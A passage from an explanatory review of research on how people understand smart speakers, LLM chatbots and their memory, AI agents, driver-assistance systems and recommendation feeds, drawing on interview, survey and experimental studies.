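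Different instructions produce very different drawings. Carolus and Wienrich analysed drawings of what people imagine an Amazon Echo or Google Home speaker looks like, and found mostly humans and humanoid robots. In *How do employees imagine AI they want to work with*, Straka, Koch and colleagues (2023) sorted drawings by 174 workers into six categories that ranged from human-shaped to animal-shaped. People can draw a robot without believing that there is one inside the speaker. Carolus and Wienrich's participants were picturing a character, and the workers were drawing something they would like to have. Of the three studies, only Horstmann and colleagues' asked how the device works, and its participants responded with recordings and databases.

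One person can also hold several views of a voice assistant at once. In *Exploring Users’ Mental Models for Anthropomorphized Voice Assistants through Psychological Approaches*, a participant who had made a collage about a voice assistant called it "a very cute friend" and a tremendous analyst, but also said it was sometimes stupid. Giving this person a single label would lose most of that answer.

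Cena and Grasso reviewed 48 studies published between 2000 and 2023 and found that people's mental models of conversational agents depend on how an agent communicates, whether it has a body and what role it plays. They also found no standard way of evaluating these mental models. Because the review stops in 2023, it covers little research on chatbots built on large language models.

### Where the answers come from

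A chatbot built on a language model writes its reply piece by piece, choosing likely continuations based on patterns it learned in training. In a survey reported in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), only 28% of respondents picked the option closest to this, that the system guesses what words should come next. Another 45% thought it looked up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background wrote each answer.

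Regular users did no better: 27% chose the right answer and 44% chose the database. This matches the finding that people can use a thermostat for decades without learning how it works. But the question was multiple choice, and some people who understand language models fairly well might still reject "guessing" as a description of what the models do. Many chatbots now also search the web before they reply, so "looking up" fairly describes part of what they do. The mistake is to think that the chatbot copies out what it found. Someone who believes this will expect missing answers but not invented ones.

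Brachman, Kunde and colleagues (2025) studied this more closely in *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, with 24 participants from a large international technology company. According to the summary in *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), the participants asked a chatbot for information in ordinary language. The chatbot was "agentic", meaning it could take steps of its own, such as choosing which sources to consult. Seventeen participants described it in terms of search, and only nine mentioned language models or similar concepts.

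The 17 people who talked about search were right about one stage, because the chatbot did search, though the summary treats such talk as a familiar analogy that can mislead. They may have overlooked the next stage, in which a language model writes an answer from the sources and can misstate them. Many participants judged accuracy by simple signs such as the length of the response, rather than by how credible the sources were, and they were highly confident in some incorrect answers. Length is a reasonable sign with people, because someone who talks in detail about a subject has usually studied it, but a language model can write a long wrong answer as easily as a short one.

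Sixteen of the 24 participants said they wanted more detail about how the system reasoned, and 11 of those 16 opened the details on offer. That share is higher than one would expect given that Squid's users mostly ignored its charts, but these participants were in a study about understanding the chatbot. The share would probably be lower among people using it unobserved at home.

### What a chatbot remembers

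Several chatbots now have a memory. In ChatGPT, software saves short notes about the user during a conversation and supplies them to the language model in later conversations. This does not change the model itself. A company may also use people's conversations to train future models, a separate and much slower process that does change the model.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in Chinese about LLM memory, with ChatGPT as the main example, and found four kinds of answer.

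The first was that memory lasts for one conversation. "The LLM's memory can only be maintained in the same dialogue window," one participant said. This is true of a chatbot without a memory feature, so these people's model may once have been accurate and since gone out of date.

In the second, memory is a form of training. A design student wondered whether the company took old chats, labelled them and put them into the model, and worried about personal information ending up there. This confuses memory with training, but the worry doesn't depend on that mistake, since the company may well train on chats, depending on its policy and the user's settings.

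A third group thought the chatbot processes what users tell it. One participant with a software engineering background said it analyses the conversation, extracts the points it needs to remember and puts them in a separate "memory", which is close to what ChatGPT does. Another thought it adds the earlier conversation to each new question. This explains well how chatbots keep track of a single conversation, but not how they recall things from another one.

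Finally, many people said they didn't know. They included an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

Zhang and colleagues do not say how many people gave each answer. All 18 participants were between 19 and 27, and most studied or worked in technical fields, so a broader group would probably include more people in the last category.

These beliefs can be compared with what ChatGPT actually stores in its memory. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested their own data under European data protection law and then donated it. The researchers found 2,050 saved memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

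Only 84 of these memories, or 4%, followed a message in which the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember something, with words such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT saved the other 96% without such a request, which OpenAI states in its documentation can happen. The true share of requested memories could be somewhat higher, because a search for set phrases misses requests worded differently. But users who think ChatGPT remembers only what they tell it to are almost certainly wrong.

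People who think the system remembers everything are also wrong. Even in the conversations that produced memories, only about one in 11 of the 22,971 user messages led to a saved memory. This makes the rule for what the system saves very hard to learn by watching, since users would have to notice which of their remarks it kept, and few people watch it that closely.

About half the memory entries described something psychological, such as a wish, a plan or an emotion, which might also surprise people who think of memory as a list of facts. One entry described a fear of failure when making major career decisions. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the entries came directly from what the user had said.

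A user who read the documentation carefully could also end up with a false belief. OpenAI says that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues found health information in the ChatGPT memories of 35% of participants. This figure is rough because they labeled the entries with a language model, which agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. Still, a researcher who built the system model from OpenAI's documentation alone would have marked some users wrong for correctly suspecting that ChatGPT had noted their illnesses.

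Beliefs about memory affect how people try to correct the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues report that people who think memory ends with the conversation start a new chat when the chatbot gets stuck on a bad instruction. This works if the problem is confined to that chat. But suppose Helen asks for a week of vegan recipes because a friend is staying, and the chatbot saves a note that Helen is vegan. The note will carry over to a new chat, and Helen may conclude that the chatbot is stubborn. To fix the problem, she has to know that there is a list of saved memories she can edit. The Nest owner whose pregnant daughter came to stay had the same trouble with a temporary change.

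People can also be disappointed when a chatbot forgets. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), participants who had set up chatbots for emotional support noticed that they did not consistently remember every conversation. The cause was a storage limit set by OpenAI. Forgetting caused by a full memory store is not a sign of inattention, as it may be in a friend. One participant wanted to block certain memories temporarily and restore them later, which a friend could not do.

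### Which beliefs a researcher can check

Companies publish a good deal about their assistants and keep the rest secret. Hoefer points out that the training details of many language models, including the sources of their data, are proprietary. That leaves researchers able to mark some beliefs and not others:

| What a user might believe | What a researcher could check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Its memory ends when I close the chat | OpenAI's documentation and the user's own list of memories | False if memory is on |
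| It saves only what I ask it to save | Saved memories and the messages before them | False |
| It trains on my chats | The company's policy and the user's settings | Depends on both, and an outsider can't tell whether one chat changed a model |
| It looked that answer up | Whether the chatbot ran a search, if it shows this | Varies from one reply to the next |
| It used the sources it lists | Whether the sources support the answer | Partly checkable, since a model can write a correct sentence without relying on the source |
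| It learned this from a particular website | Nothing, if the company keeps its training data secret | Unknown |
| My speaker sends Amazon everything I say | Amazon's own account | False, according to Amazon |

For *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) interviewed 17 smart-speaker users, who also kept diaries, and 17 non-users, some of whom gave distrust as a reason for not having one. Amazon says that an Echo can detect its wake word, such as "Alexa", without listening in on personal conversations, and that a blue light shows when it is taking a request, which it then sends to Amazon's servers. Owners can review and manage the recordings. An engineer could test part of this by measuring when a speaker sends data. But nobody outside the company can fully check what happens to a recording once it arrives, so researchers can record a user's distrust of Amazon on that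 point but can't score it as correct or incorrect.

Researchers can avoid the problem by studying a chatbot whose instructions they can reveal. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a month-long study in which 22 users gradually saw the chatbot's hidden instructions and the picture it had built up of each user. As with Squid, researchers can check users' beliefs against known facts about the system, but the results may not apply to commercial products.

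### When the system acts on the user's behalf

A chatbot that books a hotel passes personal details to several companies, and how users understand this arrangement affects whom they trust. In a booking exercise run by Wang and colleagues, participants used invented personal details and stopped before the final step. If the chatbot did not produce a successful booking, the researchers showed a screenshot of one. They then asked participants to draw where their data had gone.

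The drawings of Gemini fell into four types. Four people thought Gemini collected their details and passed them to Google. Four saw Gemini as only an interface to Google, and four thought Gemini and Google were the same thing. The remaining nine drew Gemini passing their details straight to the hotel service and did not show Google as a company. All 21 people drew ChatGPT passing their details straight to the hotel service, and none included OpenAI.

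OpenAI runs ChatGPT, so whatever a user types goes to OpenAI first. Participants may have left the company out of their drawings because it seemed too obvious to include, just as Ruth might not mention air temperature when explaining her thermostat. But they also trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more and had fewer concerns about it, which suggests that many had overlooked OpenAI. With Gemini, one woman would have given her card number because she trusted Google, while a student refused because of Google's record on privacy.

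People with technical knowledge also use human analogies for AI. Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built or experimented with systems in which several AI agents work together. The study required at least intermediate knowledge of such systems, so the participants were not lay users. Their analogies for the agents included a team of experts, the front and back offices of a business, the trades on a building site and a personal shopping assistant. The last three came from one participant, so the list does not show how common such analogies are. Other participants compared agents to small software functions with predictable outputs.

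Each analogy is partly wrong. Someone who imagines a building site would expect agents to catch each other's mistakes, as a plumber would notice a wall the carpenter had put in the wrong place. But the Microsoft employees reported that one agent's error could feed into the next and grow, and that agents sometimes got stuck in loops until a person noticed. The comparison with software functions fails because the same request can produce different results.

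In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people tried typical tasks with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. They were generally impressed, but the agents' capabilities did not match their mental models. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that can act through a user's own accounts, are newer than these interviews and trials, so applying the findings to their users is extrapolation. A person who has connected her own accounts also has more to lose than someone booking a hotel with invented details.

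Sanchez and colleagues mention a coding agent and an "ignore" list, an example of how a small misunderstanding can have serious consequences. The list belongs to Git, a program that keeps a history of a software project. It tells Git which files to leave out of that history, and so out of any copy the owner shares through Git. The files stay on the computer.

Suppose Omar runs a small online shop and asks a coding agent to repair the checkout page. The password for his payment service is in a file on the ignore list, which is only an instruction to Git, but he believes it also keeps the agent out. The agent can open the file like any other in the folder unless its own settings forbid this. If it does, the contents go to the company that runs the language model. Some agents' search tools skip ignored files by default, so Omar's belief might seem correct for weeks, until the agent opens the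 file directly because the checkout code refers to it.

If Omar had the same belief about a chatbot that could only talk, nothing would happen unless he pasted the password into the chat himself. A wrong belief about a chatbot usually leads to a bad answer, which the user can read and reject before acting on it. When an agent acts, the user may never see the step that went wrong, and some steps can't be undone. Omar can turn his heating back down, but he can't take back the password. He can only change it, and he will do that only if he finds out what happened.

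A prediction task would reveal this mistake with little effort. Before the agent starts, a researcher or the software could show Omar a list of his files and ask which ones the agent can read.

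## Surveys about driver assistance and recommendation feeds

Interviews can uncover a mistake like Omar's, but they can't show precisely how common it is. A survey asks hundreds or thousands of people the same questions and counts the answers. Based on Goodhew and colleagues' 25 interviews, the share of people with the valve theory could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. If 160 of 1,000 randomly chosen householders had described the theory, the range would have been about 14% to 18%.

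The narrower range holds only if the 1,000 people resemble everyone else. If they all signed up because they like gadgets, it applies only to people who like gadgets. Researchers also can't ask follow-up questions in a survey. Bill compared his thermostat to a gas pedal because Kempton asked him an open question and let him talk, whereas someone ticking a box has to choose among answers the researcher wrote.

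### Which parts of driver assistance learn

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows the car to keep a gap behind a slower vehicle. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. A car that does both at once has partial automation, or Level 2 on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, and its driver is still responsible for everything the car does.

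Traditional adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, usually with radar, and brakes according to rules that engineers wrote. Lane centring relies more on learning, because manufacturers train its software on large numbers of road images to find the lane in a camera image. In many cars a conventional formula then turns the lane's position into a steering command. Some of the newest systems, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving, use a neural network trained on recorded driving for most of the path from camera to steering wheel.

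Nearly all this learning happens at the manufacturer, before the sale or between software updates. Few cars learn from their owners as a Nest does, though Hyundai announced a cruise control in 2019 that adapts to its driver's habits. Studies of adaptive cruise control therefore show how people understand what a system senses and does, but not how they understand learning. They may also understate the difficulty of the driver's task with a learned system. An engineer can tell drivers that a certain radar ignores stationary vehicles, but nobody can list every worn lane marking that a trained camera will misread.

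### Scoring what drivers know

The fullest recent survey is by Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that American motoring clubs help to fund. In August and September 2025, 3,466 American drivers marked 28 statements as true or false, 16 about adaptive cruise control and 12 about lane centring, and rated their confidence in each answer. The statements included the false claim that adaptive cruise control brakes with full power when a frontal crash is imminent and the true claim that sun glare can affect lane centring. The researchers put these questions before any that named or described the systems, so that the rest of the survey would not give the answers away.

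Most of the analysis covers 2,267 people who had bought a car with some form of driver assistance in the past five years.

| | New-car buyers | Used-car buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on adaptive cruise control | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| Correct answers on lane centring | 66.8% | 67.2% |
| Average confidence about adaptive cruise control | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Owners of adaptive cruise control who gave their own understanding the top rating | 44% | 38% |

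Someone who guessed every answer would get about half of them right. If a driver knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, she will score k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 65% means that she knows only 30%, or about five of the 16 statements on cruise control. This calculation assumes that people either know or guess. A driver who knew half the answers, was confidently wrong about a fifth and guessed the rest would also score 65%, so the total score can't distinguish the two drivers, even though confident mistakes are the most likely to get a driver hurt.

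New-car buyers thought they understood driver assistance systems better than used-car buyers did, but they knew no more about them. An earlier study, summarised by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), likewise found that owning a car with these features seemed to raise drivers' confidence without improving their mental models. Mason and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey in which owners of adaptive cruise control answered 52% of questions about it correctly and non-owners 47%. Using an ordinary thermostat every day did not teach people how it works either.

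When asked directly in the 2025 survey, only 2% of owners said they did not understand their adaptive cruise control, yet 31% were unsure whether it worked in stop-and-go traffic. In a 2021 quiz about self-driving cars, people who said they knew "a great deal" were less likely than others to answer correctly (reported in Streetsblog, 2021).

Part of the reason may be that sellers rarely explain the technology's limits. Only 12% of new-car buyers and 6% of used-car buyers remembered the seller explaining when adaptive cruise control might not work as expected. Many respondents also showed little interest in learning more. The survey ended with a link to a five-minute explanation, but 4% of respondents read any of it. Those who saw their own test scores beside the link were the least likely to click on it, at 6%, compared with 14% of those who saw a neutral message. Perhaps the score satisfied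 their curiosity or discouraged them.

The respondents were paid online survey-takers. Only 6% were 65 or older, and few had a high school education or less. The researchers also set quotas for new-car buyers, so the survey can't show how common such buyers are. The comparison between the two kinds of buyer is more reliable than the scores because both groups came from the same pool.

### When owners describe a different car

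General questions about cruise control miss differences between brands. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, asked 1,260 owners how their own cars behave. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which employs two of the researchers, had tested the four systems in these cars in the same manoeuvre on a track, so the researchers could check the owners' answers against what the cars did.

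At the time of the survey, between August 2023 and March 2024, lane centring in Ford and Nissan cars stayed on while the driver steered within the lane. In Tesla and General Motors cars it switched off, and the General Motors system came back on only after the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and the system could detect the lane lines. Each owner watched a video of a car moving from one side of its lane to the other, then said what their own system would do. Most owners of all four brands thought it would stay on, which was wrong for the Tesla and General Motors cars.

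The mistake matters because a Tesla driver who steered away from a lorry and then relaxed his grip might expect steering support that was no longer there. The researchers suggest that people generalise from other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, which remain available while the driver steers. If so, Ford and Tesla owners may have made the same assumption, which was correct only for Ford's system, and a survey of Ford owners alone would have recorded widespread understanding.

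Owners were also confused about when they could take their hands off the wheel. Tesla and Nissan required drivers to keep their hands on it, but 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought they could take them off for 30 seconds or longer. General Motors and Ford allowed and advertised hands-free driving on certain roads, yet 59% of General Motors owners and 46% of Ford owners thought their systems were not designed for long periods of hands-free driving. All respondents used their system at least sometimes, and before starting the survey they had to find three of its symbols on a picture of the dashboard. Nearly 1,500 people failed that test, so drivers in general probably know less than the respondents did.

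### Beliefs that the question supplies

Drivers who have never thought about what lane centring does while they steer can still pick an answer after watching a video about it. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues offered "I don't know" as an option, but so few people chose it that the researchers left those answers out of the analysis. In the 2025 survey, by contrast, more than a quarter of owners ticked "not sure" when asked whether their lane centring could work without adaptive cruise control. The regular users in Mueller's survey may have known more, but the general pattern of their answers suggests that many made reasonable guesses.

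People can also form a belief from a single word. In a 2019 survey described in InsideEVs' *IIHS*, researchers told people the name of a driver-assistance system, but not its manufacturer, and asked what would be safe while using it. For "Autopilot", 48% said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. Some may have recognised Tesla's product, but others could only have been interpreting the name. The result shows what the name suggests to people, which is useful to a company choosing one, but it can't show that 48% of drivers already held this belief.

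Goodhew and colleagues' interviews allow a rough estimate of how much a forced choice can distort a result. If a survey had asked the same 25 people to choose between the feedback theory and the valve theory, and the nine whose accounts were too vague to classify had split evenly, the valve theory's share would have risen from 16% to 34%. The whole increase would have come from counting people with no clear theory as holding the wrong one.

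Some surveys teach respondents about a subject before asking about it. For *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) showed respondents a video explaining the levels of automation before asking about them. They also weighted the answers to match the American population, according to an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) brief. The video suits a survey of attitudes, because people can't say whether they want a Level 2 car without knowing what one is, but it would invalidate a survey of what they already know.

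A survey question can also mix beliefs about a system with attitudes to risk. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. A driver might say this because he thinks the car can drive itself, or because he knows it can't and likes taking risks. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that most Super Cruise owners were men over 50, while Autopilot owners were younger, so the gap between brands may partly reflect who buys them.

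Researchers can reduce these problems by asking people to describe a system in their own words before showing them any options. Mason and colleagues mention a 2023 study that did this with car buyers. A researcher could also include an invented feature among the real ones, such as cruise control that detects horns. If a fifth of drivers say their car has it, about a fifth may be agreeing with the real features on as little basis. Neither method allows the back-and-forth of an interview, but both show how far to trust a survey's percentages.

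### Limits that drivers never meet

A single survey can't show how a driver's mental model changes with use. Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems followed 51 drivers from their first drive with adaptive cruise control, in work that forms part of Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. Each driver read one of three descriptions of the same system, with 17 drivers in each group. One description was correct and included the situations the system could not handle, one left these problems out, and one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times in six weeks and filled in a questionnaire about how the system worked.

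By the end, all three groups' mental models had moved towards that of the correctly informed group. Experience corrected people here, unlike in the office study by Tullio and colleagues. The conditions were more favourable because the system followed fixed rules and drivers saw its failures happen on a route they drove repeatedly.

Drivers who had read the idealised account started with slightly higher trust, but it fell from drive to drive and did not recover, because the failures surprised them. Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, who met the same failures. Drivers who had been warned of too many problems started with lower trust, but their trust also rose.

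Beggiato also measured whether drivers were prepared for the cruise control to fail. Throughout each drive, they had a second, visual task to do as often as they felt able to. A driver who expects a failure should ignore the task and watch the road. The correctly informed drivers did so from the start, while those given the idealised description did so only after experiencing an unexpected failure. The third group soon stopped being careful in places where the problems they had read about never occurred.

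Problems that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. This improved the models in the simulator, where the problems were fictitious. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues then repeated the work on a real road. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and drove the same route ten times in two months. Again, limits they did not encounter tended to fade from their models, even though these limits were real.

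Experience on the road therefore removed true beliefs as well as false ones. A driver who goes months without coming up behind a slow motorcycle gets no evidence that her car might miss one, so she will be poorly prepared when it does. Beggiato recommends that manufacturers tell buyers about all of a car's limits at the start, and that cars remind drivers of them from time to time.

The timing matters because people learned most during the first drives. Learning, trust and acceptance followed a power law, in which each drive adds less than the one before. For example, if a driver needs ten seconds to adjust a setting on her first drive, and the time falls with the square root of the number of drives, she will need 7.1 seconds on the second drive, 4.5 on the fifth and 3.2 on the tenth. In the study, all three measures had levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours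 of driving.

In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022), Carney, Gaspar and colleagues followed 39 people in the United States who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Their questionnaire scores improved over six months, mostly because they learned more about the system's limits. Beggiato's drivers may have lost knowledge of the limits instead because they had just read the manual and so had more to forget, while many of these owners had more to learn. The owners also answered the questionnaire six times, and each time it reminded them of limits they might not have encountered.

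The average combines people who knew a good deal at the start, who improved, with people who knew little, who did not improve and in some cases got worse. Some of these drivers were also highly confident. Perhaps drivers need to know roughly what to look for before they can learn anything from an odd movement of the car. Deliberately exposing them to situations the system cannot handle may help. ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* describes a simulator study in which such exposure improved people's knowledge of the system's limits.

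### From a good score to a safe reaction

A driver who knows that her car may not respond to a motorcycle can still fail to see one herself. *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance* (2020), by Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how far such knowledge helps. They divided 78 drivers who had used adaptive cruise control into two groups of 39 and taught both the basic controls. Only one group also learned in detail what the system could and could not do. On a questionnaire before the drive, that group scored 93% and the other 66%.

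In a full-size simulator, the drivers then met three hazards that the cruise control did not respond to: a work zone, a slow motorcycle, and a vehicle not directly in front. The better-informed drivers were more likely to switch off the cruise control for the motorcycle, but no more likely to do so for the other two. When drivers switched it off, the better-informed ones reacted faster in all three situations and kept further from the hazard. There were few collisions, but the less informed drivers had more of them.

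Knowledge therefore seems to give drivers more time, though the training may not explain the whole effect, because the researchers assigned drivers to groups using a screening questionnaire. The drivers had also just heard about the system's limits, and Beggiato's results suggest that the effect would fade.

Car buyers in 2025 averaged about 65%, close to the less informed group's 66%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Mason and colleagues had revised and extended the questionnaire. Still, it is worrying that people who had bought these cars did about as well as drivers whom researchers had deliberately taught very little.

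The link between score and reaction is less certain for individual drivers. Carney and colleagues' 39 owners drove in the simulator after six months, and their scores did not predict how they responded to the hazards, possibly because the sample was too small. As a group, the owners fell between the earlier study's two groups in both knowledge and driving, which the researchers take as support for a link.

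Drivers' behaviour can also vary with their car's design when their beliefs about it do not. Owners of all four brands described their lane centring similarly, but about one in 20 Ford and Nissan owners said they would take both hands off the wheel beside a swerving trailer, compared with one in ten Tesla and General Motors owners. Ford and Nissan owners were also more willing to steer away from the trailer. They may have learned from handling the wheel that the car lets them steer, without being able to say so in a questionnaire. But the owners were answering questions about videos, and people who choose a Nissan may have been more cautious to begin with.

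A driver who gets a perfect score on a survey about her car's limits may still get bored and be looking at her phone when the car reaches one of them. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers paid less attention and texted more the longer they used partial automation. Testing for this inattention requires watching people drive.

### Do people know that a feed is selected?

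People may not know that software chooses which posts appear in their feeds. In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues studied 40 Facebook users and found that 25 did not know this about their News Feed. When the researchers showed participants the posts the software had left out, many were surprised and angry. Some had thought that friends whose posts were missing had decided to exclude them.

The same year, Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray asked several hundred people whether their News Feed showed every post their friends made, and why they thought so. Most thought it didn't. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a person can know that she misses posts without knowing that an algorithm chooses what she sees. She may notice that she never saw her sister's holiday photographs and conclude that her sister hid them, or that she scrolled past too quickly. Rader and Gray could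 detect such differences only because they let people write their reasons.

Both studies are more than ten years old and concern a feed made up mainly of friends' posts. They are useful mainly for showing that wording can affect survey results. Asking people "Do you see everything?" can give quite a different picture of what the public knows than asking "Does a computer choose what you see?", even though the two sound like the same question.

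### Finding groups of people who think alike

*Exploring Mental Models for Transparent and Controllable Recommender Systems* reports interviews with ten regular Netflix users. They were uncertain and confused about its recommendations and described them in many different ways, but the researchers found four steps underlying all of the accounts: the system collects data, infers a profile of the user, compares users or items, and produces recommendations.

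Kunkel, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Group-Specific Mental Models of Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to identify mental models in larger numbers of people without interviewing each of them. They had 170 people sort cards online and used hierarchical clustering to group those who sorted them in similar ways.

For example, three people might each sort four cards: "what I watched", "my taste", "similar users" and "suggestions". Helen puts the first two together and the last two together. Omar puts the first two together and leaves the others on their own. Ruth pairs "what I watched" with "similar users", and "my taste" with "suggestions". Four cards make six possible pairs, and the distance between two people is the number of pairs that only one of them put together. Helen and Omar differ on one pair, Omar and Ruth on three, and Helen and Ruth on four. The method first joins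 Helen and Omar, who are closest, and adds Ruth last. Stopping before Ruth is added leaves two groups.

With 170 people, the same steps produce a tree of ever larger groups, and the researchers have to decide where to cut it. Some of Kunkel and colleagues' participants had a strictly procedural model, built around the steps a system goes through, and others had one built around concepts. The models could also be technical or humanised. People with procedural models tended to see the system as more transparent, and according to the paper's abstract, humanised models might affect trust.

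These groups appeared whichever recommender system people had in mind, perhaps because people think about all such systems in the same general way. But using the same set of cards could make their answers about different systems look alike. The method also doesn't show whether a group's understanding is correct, since someone may put the steps in a sensible order and still be wrong about every signal used in the first step.

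### Video feeds

TikTok's main feed, the For You page, draws on what users do in the app, not only on the accounts they follow. Users who see a stranger's video there are unlikely to mistake the feed for a list of their friends' posts, so it is more useful to ask what they think drives it. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports that, in earlier research, TikTok users often pointed to a video's engagement, when it was posted and how many hashtags it had. Creators control the last two, so knowing about them would help someone trying to reach an audience more than someone wondering why she keeps seeing videos about divorce, for whom her own viewing matters more.

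Most of what researchers know about such beliefs comes from small interview studies. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) describes interviews with 15 American users, who explained the algorithm partly in terms of personality and social presence. It also points out that users can hardly check their theories because the algorithms are mostly private. A larger survey would show how many people hold each theory, but researchers would still find it hard to check whether the theories are right. They can drive a Tesla on a test track to see whether its lane centring stays on, but to test a feed they have to run audits, in which they give the system controlled behaviour and record what it recommends.

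TikTok's "Not Interested" button shows why both surveys and audits are necessary. According to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), users report that pressing it doesn't stop TikTok from recommending similar videos. The paper develops a way to audit the mobile app because earlier audits had mainly covered the website. A survey could establish how many people believe the button is useless, and an audit could establish what it does. It might, for example, suppress one video or creator when the user expected it to remove a whole subject. In that case, users would have correctly noticed that similar videos keep coming but misunderstood why, and those who gave up on the button would have stopped giving the only feedback they knew they were giving.

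## Experiments that teach or explain how a system works

Surveys can measure how common a wrong belief about a system is. To test whether a more accurate belief would help people, researchers change what participants know, usually by explaining the system to some of them and not to others. They then measure whether the explanation improved participants' mental models, and whether better models helped them predict what the system would do, correct it or notice its mistakes. Several experiments have found that explanations improve mental models, but there is less evidence that better models help people with these tasks.

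### A fifteen-minute lesson about an internet radio

For a 2012 experiment, Kulesza and colleagues built a radio that let listeners start a station from one artist and then steer it, for example by telling it to prefer garage rock or never to play songs from the 1980s. All 62 participants had a 15-minute tutorial on how to use it. Thirty of them, chosen at random, spent another 15 minutes learning how it worked. They heard how it identified similar artists by comparing the words people used about them, where it found those words, and what it could measure in the sound.

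The researchers tested everyone with six multiple-choice questions. Each gave a goal, such as getting more music like the Beatles, and four possible actions. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, multiplied by the participant's confidence rating from 1 to 4. Four right answers at full confidence and two wrong ones at the lowest confidence would score 16 − 2 = 14 out of a possible 24. Unlike the percentages in the AAA Foundation's driver survey, this score falls furthest when people are confidently wrong.

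The group that had the extra lesson scored higher straight afterwards and still did five days later, having used the radio as they pleased in between. The published statistics imply a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations on the first day and nearly 1 on the fifth, which is large by the usual conventions. The taught group was also more confident at first, rating their own understanding at 5.6 out of 7 on the first day and 5.3 on the fifth. By then the untaught listeners had become just as confident, though they still scored lower.

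Despite these scores, the taught group was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists. Improvement in understanding accounted for only about 6% of the variation in satisfaction, and the relationship just missed statistical significance. The radio's library may have hidden some benefit, since it held only about 5,300 artists and listeners could not get it to play others, however well they understood it.

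The lesson may also have made people more confident with computers in general, as this confidence rose in 22 of the 30 taught participants and 16 of the 32 others. The researchers called the first figure significant because it differs from an even split, but comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

The test also favoured the taught group, because the researchers' lesson described how the radio responded to each control, and the test questions were about which control to use. Still, lay users can clearly learn a good deal about a recommender in 15 minutes from a person who follows a script and answers their questions.

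### How much to explain

A product can't send a tutor to every customer, so it has to explain itself. In their 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues asked how much a written explanation should contain. Each of 17 people listened to up to eight songs that a recommender had picked for them, with paper sheets explaining the choices, and said after each song why they thought it had come up. The sheets varied in soundness and completeness:

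| Version | How the sheets explained the choice of song | What else they covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the 100 decision trees that the recommender really used | All 15 listeners with similar taste, the recommender's confidence, a diagram of the whole process |
| Medium on both | One tree that approximated the 100 | Ten similar listeners, the confidence |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the real trees | Five similar listeners |
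| Complete but simplified | A single feature, such as loudness | The same as the sound and complete version |

The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements each person made from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The best score was 8.4. People with the sound and complete sheets took three of the top four places. Most of those who saw the medium version scored near the bottom, though the researchers had expected it to do best as a compromise between too much and too little.

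With four or five people per version, one keen participant could change the ranking. Participants' comments while they listened are more informative. Those with sound but incomplete sheets studied the decision trees closely and still couldn't make much sense of them. Those with the simplified sheets, which were otherwise the most complete, could tell that something was missing. One didn't understand why the explanation kept going back to loudness and never used energy or anything else. The three people who trusted their explanations least were all in this group, and they were right that the explanations had been simplified.

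Every participant at some point thought the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though all the sheets listed every input. One participant read the list several times, asked whether the computer took account of lyrics, read it again, and concluded that it probably didn't. People seem to treat such a list as examples rather than a complete list. Designers might do better to state what a system can't sense, such as "no microphone" for a thermostat.

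The diagram of the whole process attracted little attention, but half of the people who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. They may have been the most curious to begin with. Hardly anyone used the recommender's confidence figure, which two people mentioned once each.

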